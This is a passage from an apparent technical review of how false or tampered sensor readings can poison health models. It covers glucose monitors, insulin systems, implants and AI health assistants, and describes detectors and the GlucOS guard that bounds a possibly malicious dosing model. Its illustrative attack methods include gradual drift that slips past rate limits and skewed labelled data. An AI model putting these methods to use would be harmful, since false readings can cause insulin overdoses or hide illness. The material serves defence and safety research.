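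Elnawawy and colleagues did not retrain the models on the altered readings, but they note that many medical systems periodically retrain on recent data. A monitor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so one day of false readings would make up about 2.9% of a personal model's 10,000 training samples but only about 0.5% of the shared model's 60,000. Researchers would have to retrain both models to find out how much difference this would make.

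Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on such a system, but at least one apparent near miss has occurred. The security company Pen Test Partners says it found glucose readings from a few thousand devices in online storage that outsiders could edit. Its staff concluded that the readings probably came from a clinical trial of automated insulin dosing, and that someone could have raised the values and caused overdoses. If developers had also used the stored readings to train a model, one intruder could have poisoned it by altering many patients' readings.

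### When devices fail without an attacker

Recalls show how inaccurate readings can harm patients. When Abbott (2025) announced the recall of Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that read too low, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide "potentially associated" with the fault. FDA later listed 860 serious injuries and seven deaths "associated with this issue". Neither wording means that the sensors caused every case.

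Abbott traced the fault to one production line that had made about 3 million sensors for the US market. It estimated that half of them had already expired or been used. Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (2026), which also lists Abbott's earlier recalls, gives the cause as a possible build-up of carbon in the sensor. Only 57 of the first 736 events, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States. Abbott does not say how many sensors gave false readings, so it isn't possible to calculate how often a faulty sensor led to harm.

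These sensors can replace fingerstick tests for most treatment decisions and send their readings to other devices. An automated insulin system that received falsely low readings could reduce insulin without asking the user. Neither Abbott nor FDA says how many of the injured people used automated delivery. Bird and colleagues write that some users had high glucose for days without noticing. That is long enough for a system such as Omnipod 5 to lower its basal rate, which could then still be too low after the user replaced the faulty sensor. No published account of the recall describes harm from a basal rate that stayed too low after replacement, and investigators would find it hard to separate from harm that occurred while the faulty sensor was in use.

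In an earlier recall, FDA announced in 2024 that a small number of Libre 3 sensors might read too high, which is more immediately dangerous than reading too low. The enforcement record, *FDA recall Z-2692-2024*, warns that users might calculate larger correction doses than they needed and might miss low glucose because the sensor showed a normal or high value. A falsely high reading can therefore cause an overdose and hide the low glucose that results. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) reports two injuries and no deaths by September of that year.

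Stopping insulin in response to a doubtful signal can also be unsafe. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that could falsely detect a blockage. The pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. The fault was in the pump's own check for blockages, so it could occur even when the glucose readings were accurate.

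| Fault | Likely mistake | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 sensors read too high | Too much insulin, or a missed low | 2 injuries and no deaths by September 2024 |
| Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors read too low | Too little insulin, or unnecessary carbohydrate | 860 serious injuries and 7 deaths by January 7, 2026 |
| Tandem Mobi pumps detect false blockages | Insulin stops until the user restarts it | 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, 2026 |

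The reported injuries don't show which fault was most dangerous, because the products had different numbers of users and some injuries go unreported. But they show that wrong signals can hurt hundreds of people even when nobody times them to do the most harm. An attacker could time them that way, for example by waiting until the victim was asleep, but would first need access to the victim's device. A manufacturing fault can affect many users at once without such access.

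A single recall can also involve both kinds of failure. Recall Atlas lists a recall of Abbott's Lingo biosensor app on December 2, 2026, for a security vulnerability and long losses of connection to the sensor. It is unclear from the entry whether the vulnerability would have let anyone alter readings.

### Brain stimulators and pacemakers

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. A conventional stimulator delivers pulses at a fixed strength, while an adaptive one also records brain activity near the electrodes and adjusts the strength in response. It typically measures the beta rhythm, activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff. The device increases stimulation when the rhythm rises above a threshold and reduces stimulation when the rhythm weakens. A clinician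 sets the thresholds and the maximum and minimum strength.

A false beta signal could drive stimulation to either limit, but no further if the limits work. This could cause side effects at the maximum or let symptoms return at the minimum. "Adaptive" here refers to the strength of the pulses. If the thresholds stay where the clinician set them, the device doesn't learn from the false signal and normal stimulation resumes when true signals return, so this would be evasion.

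False recordings could still have a lasting effect if a clinician used them to choose new thresholds. A stimulator that adjusted its own thresholds could be poisoned directly.

Some pacemakers adjust their own settings. A rate-responsive pacemaker raises the heart rate during exercise for people whose heart doesn't speed up enough by itself. It usually estimates exertion with a motion sensor, and some models also measure breathing. The clinician sets lower and upper limits for the sensor-driven rate. Some models adjust how strongly they respond to exertion by comparing the wearer's recent pacing rates with a target pattern.

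In a simplified example with invented figures, a pacemaker scores exertion from 0 to 100 and sets the heart rate to 60 beats a minute plus 0.6 for each point, up to a maximum of 120. A brisk walk that scores 50 gives a rate of 90. A false score of 100 raises the rate to 120 while the wearer is resting.

If the false scores continue for weeks, the pacemaker will record too much time at high rates and may reduce k to 0.4. When the scores become accurate again, the lower k gives a rate of only 80 on the same walk, and the wearer may feel tired or breathless. A doctor who saw the patient only after the attack would look for the wrong kind of fault, because the heart now beats too slowly, whereas the false readings had made it beat too fast. Checking the clinician's limits wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the rate never goes outside them.

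Giansanti warns that incorrect data could make a pacemaker produce the wrong pulses and cause fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that can kill quickly. The editorial offers no experiment to support this. A maximum rate would limit the effect of a false motion signal, but it would not prevent errors in detecting the heart's own beats. A pacemaker withholds its pulses when it detects those beats, so false detections could stop it from pacing a patient who depends on it, and missed beats could lead it to send a pulse at a dangerous moment. Both failures would be immediate and involve no learning.

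There is much less evidence on poisoning implants than on poisoning insulin systems. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, reviewed the security of devices that connect to the brain and included the machine-learning models that process brain signals among the possible targets. They conclude that there is "concerningly little research" on the security of these devices, given how fast the technology is developing. The examples above of poisoned thresholds and pacing rates are inferred from how the devices work and have not been shown in experiments.

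The known security problems mostly concern commands sent to a device, not false signals from its sensors. The security company Blue Goat Cyber (2026) lists a warning that an attacker within Bluetooth range could change the stimulation from the Flow Neuroscience FL-100, a non-implanted brain stimulator, and override its safety limits. Another warning concerns hidden commands that could disable electrical safety mechanisms in the Pulsetto vagus nerve stimulator. Elnawawy and colleagues write of security breaches in pacemakers, but the news story they cite describes a recall of 500,000 pacemakers over the risk of hacking. They also report that former US Vice President Dick Cheney had his pacemaker's wireless functions switched off because he feared someone might send it a signal to stop his heart.

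Someone who can send such commands can do harm immediately and has little reason to spend weeks misleading a model. Blocking unauthorised commands is therefore the more urgent protection for an implant, but it would not stop a false signal from the implant's own sensor.

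## When a person acts on wrong health advice

Most health apps only give advice, which the user can question or ignore, whereas an insulin pump can deliver a dose before anyone has looked at the reading. How well this protects users depends on whether they get other evidence that the advice is wrong, and get it in time. Someone whose watch shows 300 steps after a ten-mile walk knows the watch has miscounted, but nobody can feel whether their heart-rate variability, the small differences in time between heartbeats, is 35 milliseconds or 50.

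### False reassurance, false alarms and wrong instructions

False reassurance leads someone who needs help to believe that nothing is wrong. Suppose a woman feels her heart fluttering, and one in five people with her symptoms has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of a stroke. In this invented example, her watch detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without the condition. If the watch finds nothing, the chance that she has it falls to

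(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%

and she might reasonably decide to wait. But if malware supplies the app with a regular pulse, the app will find nothing whether she is ill or not. Her risk is still 20%, although she has good reason to think it is below 3%. She would have been safer without the watch, because the fluttering alone might have sent her to a doctor. A missed fall does similar harm, since a caregiver who relies on alerts has less reason to phone.

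False alarms can happen even when nobody has tampered with the data. In January 2026, the Washington Post columnist Geoff Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of Apple Watch data, including 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a reprint of the column, reports that Fowler panicked and contacted his doctor, who said his risk of a heart attack was very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment "baseless".

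ChatGPT had relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that these estimates are 13% too low on average. Fowler's recorded resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated the jumps as changes in his health. An attacker who lowered the VO2 max estimates could presumably cause similar alarm.

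The grade frightened Fowler, although his doctor didn't believe it. The doctor then ordered another blood test to look more closely at his heart health, a test that neither ChatGPT nor Claude had suggested. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) asks whether the test was necessary or the doctor was just being cautious.

Wrong advice can cause harm within the hour. Suppose a man who takes insulin asks an assistant whether he should eat before a run. His true glucose is 95 mg/dL, but the app has a false reading of 175, so the assistant tells him he doesn't need a snack. If the run lowers his glucose by 50, he will finish at a dangerously low 45 instead of the 125 he expected. He may also miss warning signs such as sweating and a fast heartbeat, because running causes them too. A fingerstick test would reveal the error, but he has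 no particular reason to do one.

Wrong advice about medication may take longer to cause harm, but it can be harder to discover. If someone halves their dose of blood-pressure medication because of falsely low readings, the same false readings will hide the rise in pressure that follows.

### Assistants that read wearable data

When Fowler tested ChatGPT Health, it was open only to people admitted from a waiting list. OpenAI had announced it that month as a separate health section within ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). In July, OpenAI opened it to US users and let them connect Apple Health and their medical records (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). It became available on Mac and Android in November (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*, 2026).

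*Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) describes four competitors. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare can read Apple Health and Health Connect, the Android data store in which two security consultants planted false readings. Microsoft's Copilot Health accepts data from Apple Watch, Fitbit and Oura devices. Amazon's One Medical assistant uses medical records and can pass users on to a clinician. Verily Me, from Google's parent company, is the only one of the five in which licensed clinicians review users' records and make recommendations themselves.

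Google also has an AI Health Coach that explains wearable data, and a feature called Blood Pressure Trends that may warn of high blood pressure in a monthly report. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, notes that the small print describes the blood-pressure feature as for general wellness and information only. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise say that their assistants don't diagnose illness or replace doctors. Such disclaimers encourage users to check important advice but don't help them recognise a false reading.

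### SensorFM and the clinicians' review

In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe SensorFM, a Google research model that could give such assistants more information to use. They trained it on more than a trillion minutes of recordings from five million people. They also give the total as two billion hours, which is only 120 billion minutes, so the larger figure presumably counts several measurements for each minute.

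This first stage of training used no medical labels. The researchers hid parts of the recordings, and SensorFM learned to reconstruct them. They then used labelled data from 13,985 other people to train small models that turn SensorFM's output into predictions about 35 health conditions, habits and personal characteristics. In 34 of the 35 cases, these predictions were better than those of models built on hand-designed measurements.

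To test whether SensorFM's predictions improve advice, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write three versions of a health summary for each of 31 real people. The first version used the person's daily wearable data and facts such as their age. The second added SensorFM's predictions, for example that the person probably had high blood pressure, and the third replaced the predictions with the person's actual results. Four clinicians, who did not know which version they were reading, rated every summary on five qualities, including relevance and potential harm, for a total of 1,860 ratings.

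The clinicians rated the summaries with SensorFM's predictions significantly higher than the basic ones on all five qualities, and about the same as the summaries with actual results, with no statistically significant difference. SensorFM's mistakes may have been too few or too small to matter. Or a well-written summary containing a wrong prediction may read as well as a correct one. The clinicians had only the information in front of them and couldn't question the patient. If they could not recognise SensorFM's ordinary mistakes, they would probably not recognise the effects of poisoning either.

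An attacker would probably find SensorFM's labelled data an easier target than its trillion minutes of recordings. Many of the labels relied on what participants said about their diagnoses, medication or symptoms, and a few hundred people giving false answers would be a noticeable share of the 13,985 who supplied labelled data. The same number would be negligible among the five million who supplied recordings. Nobody has tested such an attack on SensorFM.

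### Tests with missing, outdated and false readings

When researchers removed an hour of data, SensorFM's estimate of the day's steps was still 99.7% accurate. But the model can detect where data is missing, whereas a plausible false reading looks like any other.

Everyday faults in sensor data can also make language models less accurate. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested nine models on 100 questions about ten invented people. Some of the data had missing days, some hadn't synced recently, and some included the same steps counted by both a phone and a watch. When the models received a person's whole record, they answered 84% of questions correctly if the data had no such faults, 74% if days were missing and 73% if the data was out of date.

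Two of the newest models did much better than average. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 98% of all questions correctly and GPT-6.2 Astra 96%, compared with 63% for the older Llama 3.3. Another new model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored only 82%, largely because it sometimes reached its output limit before answering. Five questions could not be answered because data was missing. Fable and Astra answered "unknown" to all five, while Llama gave an answer every time.

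Kodathala and colleagues also tried having a separate program do the calculations and pass the models a short result with warnings about data quality. This raised the nine models' average accuracy from 83% to 97%. Some models still reported an incomplete step count as the total when warned that days were missing.

The questions were mostly about totals, averages and trends, which are easier than judging someone's heart health. On answerable questions from a public set about wearable data, Fable and Astra scored only 67% and 65% when given the whole record. Even so, the best current assistants probably handle everyday faults better than Fowler's January test suggests. OpenAI said at the time that it couldn't reproduce the worst problem he found, a grade that varied between F and B when he repeated the question.

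An attacker can avoid the signs that these everyday faults leave, such as missing dates or duplicate counts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this. They replaced true sleep, pulse, glucose and blood-pressure readings with plausible invented ones and had a health assistant answer questions from them. To compare two automatic graders, they checked how often each one scored these answers lower than answers based on the true data.

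An older grader, which Google developed while testing a Fitbit assistant, identified the answer based on false readings 49% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of question, which is about as good as chance. The researchers' own grader, RubricsTree, uses more than 100 yes-or-no checks and succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. The false readings therefore made the answers clearly worse, but the experiment did not measure whether the assistant questioned those readings. A developer who tested the assistant's safety with the older grader might not have noticed that its answers were worse.

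In *HiMe*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) added unusual readings to recordings from real people and tested whether four small language models would detect them. A simple statistical rule triggered the model when the data looked odd. Once triggered, the models detected between 29% and 89% of the unusual readings. This setup is useful for finding a sudden change in someone's health, but an attacker who wanted to hide an illness would send readings that looked normal, and the rule might never trigger the model.

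HiMe also checks every number in its replies against the user's database. This prevents the language model from making up a pulse of 85, but if malware has already put a false 85 in the database, the number will pass the check.

*VitalAgent* (2026) tested how an assistant that monitors heart signals performs when one of its software tools fails. The test left the sensor signals intact, so it gives no evidence about noisy, missing or false readings. No published test appears to have measured how often a health assistant detects deliberately falsified readings.

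### Context, memory and training

These tests all put the faulty data in the assistant's context, the information it has available while writing an answer. This kind of attack is called evasion. The false data can spoil that answer and the rest of the conversation, but if the user corrects the data and starts again, the next answer will be based on accurate data.

Many assistants also have a memory of notes from earlier conversations that they can use in later ones. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in Ask Coach, a Google assistant for Fitbit users. If a user said "I love bananas", Ask Coach saved the note "Likes bananas". When two notes conflicted, it kept the newer one, and it stopped using notes after a reasonable expiry date.

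A false reading could get into this kind of memory through conversation. Suppose a user's watch wrongly shows a resting pulse of 85. The user tells the assistant they are worried, and the assistant saves the note "Has a high resting heart rate". The watch then returns to the correct figure of 60, but the note may remain until it expires or the user contradicts it. In the meantime, the assistant may suggest a training plan that is too gentle. The false reading can affect later advice much as a poisoned personal baseline would, even though the language model is unchanged. HiMe lets users read and edit what it remembers, but this helps only if they suspect that something is wrong.

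| Where the false data is | Whose advice it can affect | How to repair the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The same user's, in that conversation | Correct the data and start a new conversation |
| Memory | The same user's, in later conversations | Find and delete the false note |
| Training data | Every user's | Remove the data and retrain the model, or go back to an earlier version |

False training data can also mislead people whose own readings are accurate. OpenAI says it doesn't use data from ChatGPT Health to train its models. If it keeps to this, malware on one person's phone can't make the service give other people bad advice. False readings from the malware could still affect other people if another company collected them from the same phone to train its own model.

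### Do users and doctors notice wrong readings?

Wearable owners tend to trust their devices more than doctors do. The research company EMARKETER reports that 61% of owners are confident in the accuracy of diagnoses or treatments based on their device's heart data. Only 9% of healthcare providers find more than three-quarters of the data from consumer wearables useful.

Doctors rarely see the readings from wearables, so they seldom get the chance to correct a patient's trust in them. Few users share their data with a medical professional, although 95% told EMARKETER that they would do so to monitor their heart. *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors* (McNeal, 2026) reports on a survey repeated in 2020, 2022 and 2024. More people used wearables each time, but sharing remained low and people became less willing to do it.

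The American Medical Association's 2026 survey of more than 2,200 physicians in six countries found that most saw at least some clinical benefit in data from wearables. No more than 6% in any country said they had fully integrated the data into their work, according to the AMA's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables*. The physicians' concerns included inaccurate data and false alarms.

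At several medical appointments and emergency-room visits in 2026, doctors, nurses and paramedics all told Boxall that wearables weren't very reliable, and ran their own tests. Ciobotaru, from the Health Connect demonstration, had warned that doctors find such data hard to contradict. Both may be right, since a doctor in an emergency room can order tests immediately, while a doctor managing diabetes may have to rely on weeks of readings from home.

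Distrusting all wearable data is also different from noticing a particular error. The clinicians who dismissed Boxall's readings would not have been misled by false ones, but they might also have dismissed a genuine warning. The surveys measured how much people trusted wearable data, not whether they could recognise a false reading. Few users are likely to check as thoroughly as Fowler, who found the jumps in his resting heart rate only after asking for a ten-year chart, and found that his grade was unstable only by asking for it repeatedly.

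### Low stakes and large numbers

Most bad wellness advice would probably do little harm to a healthy person who has a doctor and consults them before doing anything drastic. They would lose an hour's sleep at most by following a bad suggestion about bedtime, and their doctor could check anything more serious. Fowler's doctor rejected the F, and Boxall's clinicians based none of their tests on wearable data.

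Many people don't ask a doctor about health data they don't understand. In a UK poll of 2,000 adults that Boxall cites, 60% had at some point looked at their health data without understanding it. More than 60% searched online for answers, and only 28% consulted a medical professional. Even those who want a doctor's opinion may have to wait, since new patients in the United States often wait more than three or four weeks for an appointment, according to Zhang and colleagues.

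Doctors are much better placed to correct false alarms than false reassurance, because a frightened user may well make an appointment, while someone who has been falsely reassured has no reason to. False reassurance is probably the more dangerous mistake. Whether advice is low-stakes also depends on who receives it. Skipping a snack before a run is harmless for most people, but not for someone who has taken insulin.

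A small error in a shared model can also affect many people. Suppose a feature warns people when their estimated systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers, is above 130. If its million users' systolic pressures are normally distributed with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 15, about 252,000 of them should get a warning. If poisoned training data makes every estimate 2 points too low, only about 212,000 will get one, and about 40,000 people will miss a warning. If the estimates are 2 points too high, about 44,000 extra people will be warned. If 28% of those consulted a professional, as in the UK poll, that would mean about 12,000 unnecessary appointments.

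Most of these people would suffer little harm. Those who missed a warning have a true pressure between 130 and 132, and the feature would still warn them if their pressure rose much further. The example therefore supports the view that a small error is a minor problem for each user, even though the total harm across users is considerable.

Rare but serious mistakes are more worrying. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If only one in 100,000 of them received and followed dangerous advice, that would be 2,300 people a week. That rate is hypothetical, and many of those conversations involve no wearable data.

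Users and their doctors would be unlikely to notice a 2-point error, because blood pressure varies by more than that from hour to hour. The company could find the error by comparing its estimates with cuff readings from many users, as long as those readings had not passed through the same compromised phones.

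## Checking readings and limiting what the model can do

A company can take months to compare its blood pressure estimates with independent cuff readings, but an insulin system has only minutes to decide whether to act on a reading. Its designers can add a check that rejects implausible readings before the model uses them, which can keep false data out of both the model's training and the next dose calculation. Because the model will still sometimes be wrong, they can also add a run-time guard, a simple, separately checked component that limits or overrides the model's output. The guard doesn't repair a poisoned model, but it limits the harm the model can do.

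### Range and rate-of-change limits

The simplest check rejects readings, and changes between readings, that are impossible in a living person. This catches crude attacks and broken sensors, but tighter limits can cause many false alarms. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested fixed rules based on medical guidelines. One rule raised an alarm if glucose left the range from 70 to 180 mg/dL, and another if it rose by more than 3 mg/dL or fell by more than 5 mg/dL in five minutes. In one simulator, the rules missed 32% of the dangerous periods. In another, they missed none but raised false alarms on 99% of the safe readings. The researchers used the rules to predict dangerous glucose levels, not to detect tampering, but a tampering check with fixed limits could also miss attacks or raise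 too many false alarms.

An attacker could get past a strict limit by raising false readings in small steps, as with the watch's baseline. At 3 mg/dL every five minutes, a false reading could climb from 110 to 250 mg/dL in just under four hours.

*DSTAN-Med* tests four kinds of false data: a sudden spike, a frozen value, a gradual drift and a constant offset. According to the paper, the threshold alarms in clinical use detect fewer than half of the mildest attacks. The paper's detector is a neural network that separately examines how the sensors' readings relate to each other and how they change over time. On recordings from hospital monitors and wearables, it caught 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more of the attacks than the best earlier detector. The researchers had to simulate the attacks, because no public dataset contains real ones, and they trained the detector on the same four kinds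 of attack they used to test it.

Small, persistent changes are also a problem in theory. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compare each new value with a weighted average of the values just before it. They prove that this method seldom misses an attack above a minimum size. Their guarantee about false alarms covers only intermittent attackers. Neither guarantee covers someone who slightly alters every reading.

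Making the detector more sensitive can cause unnecessary alarms, because glucose is never constant, even in healthy people. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) therefore proposes raising an alarm only when a change is large enough to matter. In its example, a volunteer's automated pump never let glucose stay at a dangerous level long enough to cause harm, so no alarm was needed.

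### Signals from the same body

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and an optical sensor detects the pulse of blood that each beat sends to the wrist or finger. If the ECG shows 60 beats a minute and the optical sensor shows 90, at least one is wrong. A more precise check compares the timing of the two signals, since each pulse should arrive a fraction of a second after the electrical signal.

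Ngabonziza and colleagues propose checking sensor readings against how a patient's ECG, pulse and blood pressure normally relate to each other. These relationships vary between people, so the system would learn them for each patient. The check would run in the cloud, and only data that passed it would enter the patient's health record. This would also protect any model later trained on the record. They give no detection figures.

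The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) reports that Cai and Venkatasubramanian used blood pressure to detect altered ECGs with over 90% accuracy, even when the alterations were subtle. A wearable using this check could still raise many false alarms. If it ran the check every minute and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine recordings, its wearer would get 72 false alarms a day.

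Few people wear a continuous blood-pressure monitor, so a check that needs only an ECG and an optical pulse sensor would be more practical. *Runtime Monitoring and Statistical Approaches for Correlation Analysis of ECG and PPG* (2022) describes such checks and suggests using them to detect attacks on implants, but leaves tests on larger datasets to later work. An ECG alone may also be enough to detect tampering. *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) used ECGs from 54 people doing seven activities. Its neural networks detected alterations lasting less than a second, using features that are unique to a person and stay the same during exercise.

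Comparing signals doesn't help if malware controls all of them, because it can make a false pulse match a false ECG. A glucose monitor usually has no second sensor to compare with, so the user has to check its reading with a fingerstick test. *DiabAgent* (2026) simulates the fingerstick meter as a separate device that gives a reading only when someone uses it. A separate meter is a valuable independent source, but four tests a day would leave most of a monitor's 288 daily readings unchecked. The user should read the result on the meter's own screen, since malware on the phone could alter both values. Even genuine values can differ, because the monitor measures glucose in tissue fluid, which lags behind glucose in the blood.

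Some of the simulated monitors in *DiabAgent* let the user calibrate them with a fingerstick result. In a real device, entering a false result could shift every reading until the next calibration.

### Detectors for false glucose readings

The attack on the glucose app worked much better on some patients' data than on others'. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, used this difference to train better detectors. They simulated the attack on 12 people with type 1 diabetes, including the original six, and scored the danger of each altered prediction as

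R = S × (p − q)²

where p is the prediction from true readings, q is the prediction from false ones, and S is a severity weight. The weight is 64 if a low prediction becomes high, which could cause the worst overdose, and 32 if a normal one becomes high. Changing a prediction from 60 to 200 mg/dL therefore scores about 1.25 million, and changing one from 100 to 200 scores 320,000. The researchers chose the weights without help from clinicians, and acknowledge that different weights might have grouped the patients differently.

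These scores divided the patients into a group of three who were less vulnerable to the attack and a group of nine who were more vulnerable. The researchers trained three kinds of detector twice each, once on all 12 patients and once on only the less vulnerable group. The k-nearest-neighbours detector compares a reading with the most similar ones in its training data. The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data, and MAD-GAN is a neural network that learns patterns over time. The table shows the effect of training on only the less vulnerable group.

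| Detector | False readings caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 27.5% more | 5% lower |
| One-class support vector machine | 16.8% more | 7.5% higher |
| MAD-GAN | All, as before | About the same |

The changes are relative. No detector can catch more than 100% of false readings, so a 27.5% improvement means the k-nearest-neighbours detector must have missed more than a fifth of them when trained on everyone's data. MAD-GAN caught every false reading when trained on everyone's data, and still did when trained on only a quarter of it.

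The three less vulnerable patients tended to have normal glucose more of the time. A detector trained on people whose glucose is often high learns to treat high readings as normal, so it is more likely to accept a false high reading. When the researchers trained a detector on all the patients, it protected a patient with frequently abnormal glucose much less well than one whose glucose was usually normal. Training only on the three less vulnerable patients narrowed this gap, and the detectors performed about equally well on the nine patients left out of training.

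A detector trained on stable glucose may mistake genuine highs for an attack in a patient whose glucose is poorly controlled, much as filters for poisoned training data can reject data from unusual patients. Elnawawy and colleagues accept some extra false alarms because they consider missed attacks more dangerous. But a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of genuine readings would raise about six false alarms a day for each patient. The study also used only one dataset and one method of attack, and the researchers warn that a detector trained on older patients may fail with younger ones.

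### How GlucOS limits an untrusted model

An attack that gets past these checks may reach the dosing model, or may already have poisoned it. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental insulin system that stays safe even if its model is malicious. The model is a neural network that predicts meals and tries to give insulin before glucose rises. Users can replace it with any other model, so GlucOS doesn't rely on the model being correct.

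Every five minutes, GlucOS receives a new glucose reading and passes it, along with the user's recent glucose and insulin history, to both the model and a much simpler safe controller. The safe controller uses only the current glucose level and the insulin still active in the body. Each calculates a rate for the pump. GlucOS then adds up how much more insulin the model has given over the past three hours than the safe controller would have. The model controls the pump as long as this difference stays within a set limit. Otherwise, GlucOS reduces the dose to fit the limit.

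The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin. It relies on the idea that all correct dosing programs give the same total insulin over a long enough period and differ only in timing. A good model gives insulin for a meal early, then less later.

Suppose a user needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, so the model can give at most 3 units more in total than the safe controller would. A malicious model requests 10 units an hour when the safe controller would give 1. Over five minutes, those rates come to 0.83 and 0.08 units, a difference of 0.75.

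| Minutes | Model requests | Pump gives | Total ahead of the safe controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.83 units | 0.83 units | 0.75 units |
| 5 to 10 | 0.83 units | 0.83 units | 1.5 units |
| 10 to 15 | 0.83 units | 0.83 units | 2.25 units |
| 15 to 20 | 0.83 units | 0.83 units | 3 units |
| 20 to 25 | 0.83 units | 0.08 units | 3 units |

The attack therefore has full control of the pump for only 20 minutes. The extra 3 units of insulin could still lower the user's glucose by up to 150 mg/dL, if each unit lowers it by 50. The safe controller can compensate by pausing the background insulin for three hours while the body's own glucose production offsets the extra insulin, but Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that glucose could still go low.

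The limit, like Omnipod 5's ceiling, is looser if the background rate is too high. At 1.2 units an hour, the model could run 3.6 units ahead.

GlucOS also protects the connection to the pump. The driver, the software that translates doses into pump commands, is nearly three times as long as GlucOS's own trusted code, so it is more likely to contain errors. GlucOS records each dose it orders and compares it with the command the driver sends. If the driver adds, changes or drops a command, GlucOS blocks further commands and hands control to the user. If the dropped command was an order to cancel a dose, GlucOS sends the cancellation itself before blocking further commands.

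GlucOS checks whether the user's body responds to insulin as expected. It calculates how much glucose levels should have changed given the insulin delivered, and compares this with the readings. If glucose is falling slightly faster than expected, GlucOS raises its glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the difference reaches 30 mg/dL an hour, it stops insulin until the difference shrinks. If this lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. This check can reveal problems that checking the software would miss, such as a pump that has started delivering insulin directly into a vein.

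Venugopalan and colleagues used mathematical proofs to check the most important code in GlucOS. They found and fixed nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the user settings. Keeping the code short made the proofs practical. GlucOS calculates a dose in 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 in OpenAPS.

### Tests of GlucOS

Seven people with type 1 diabetes used GlucOS, but only one used it to deliver insulin. During a week with the neural network, that person's glucose was in the target range 97.2% of the time, up from 96.3% with the safe controller alone, and was never low. GlucOS replaced the neural network's command with the safe controller's 27.1% of the time. The other six people used only the warnings of approaching low glucose. Over two months, their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. These results are encouraging, but there was no comparison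 group, and nobody attacked the system while these people were using it.

The GlucOS researchers simulated attacks on 21 virtual people, using a malicious model that gave ten times the correct insulin dose. Without GlucOS's limit on the model, average time in the target range fell from 88.44% to zero, and the virtual patients' glucose was low all the time. With the limit, they spent an average of 78.22% of their time in range. This is above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends, but it doesn't show whether GlucOS met its own goal of less than 4% of time with low glucose, because time in range doesn't distinguish low glucose from high.

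When the model had not been compromised, the limit reduced time in range slightly, from 93.49% to 92.88% for virtual adults and from 85.23% to 82.38% for adolescents. In a separate test, the researchers attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver. GlucOS detected every command that the driver added, changed or dropped.

### If the glucose readings are false

All of these protections assume that no one has tampered with the glucose sensor's readings. Venugopalan and colleagues consider an attacker who misleads the neural network by serving the user carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate, but they exclude tampering with the sensor or its connection.

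Suppose the user's true glucose is 110 mg/dL, which is their target, but GlucOS receives a reading of 250. The safe controller receives the same false reading as the model. With no insulin on board, a simple correction would be (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units. The limit applies only to any insulin the model adds to that dose, so the pump could deliver 5.8 units to someone who needs no correction.

The other protections may not help either. The pump's commands match the orders, so they pass the driver check. An attacker can also make the false readings fall gradually, as if the insulin were working normally, which would satisfy the check on the body's response. The mathematical proof for that check assumes that the sensor's errors stay within the manufacturer's stated range, but an attacker can introduce larger errors.

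A fixed maximum dose would still work, because it doesn't depend on the readings. But it has to be high enough to cover a large meal, so it does little to protect someone who hasn't eaten. OpenAPS already had a maximum when Zhou and colleagues tested it, yet about a third of their simulated faults still led to dangerous glucose levels. Signed sensor readings would stop tampering between the sensor and GlucOS.

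GlucOS is therefore most useful after the false readings stop. Until then, the safe controller relies on the same false readings as the model. Afterward, the safe controller receives accurate readings, and GlucOS can limit a model that is still poisoned.

### Predicting hazardous doses

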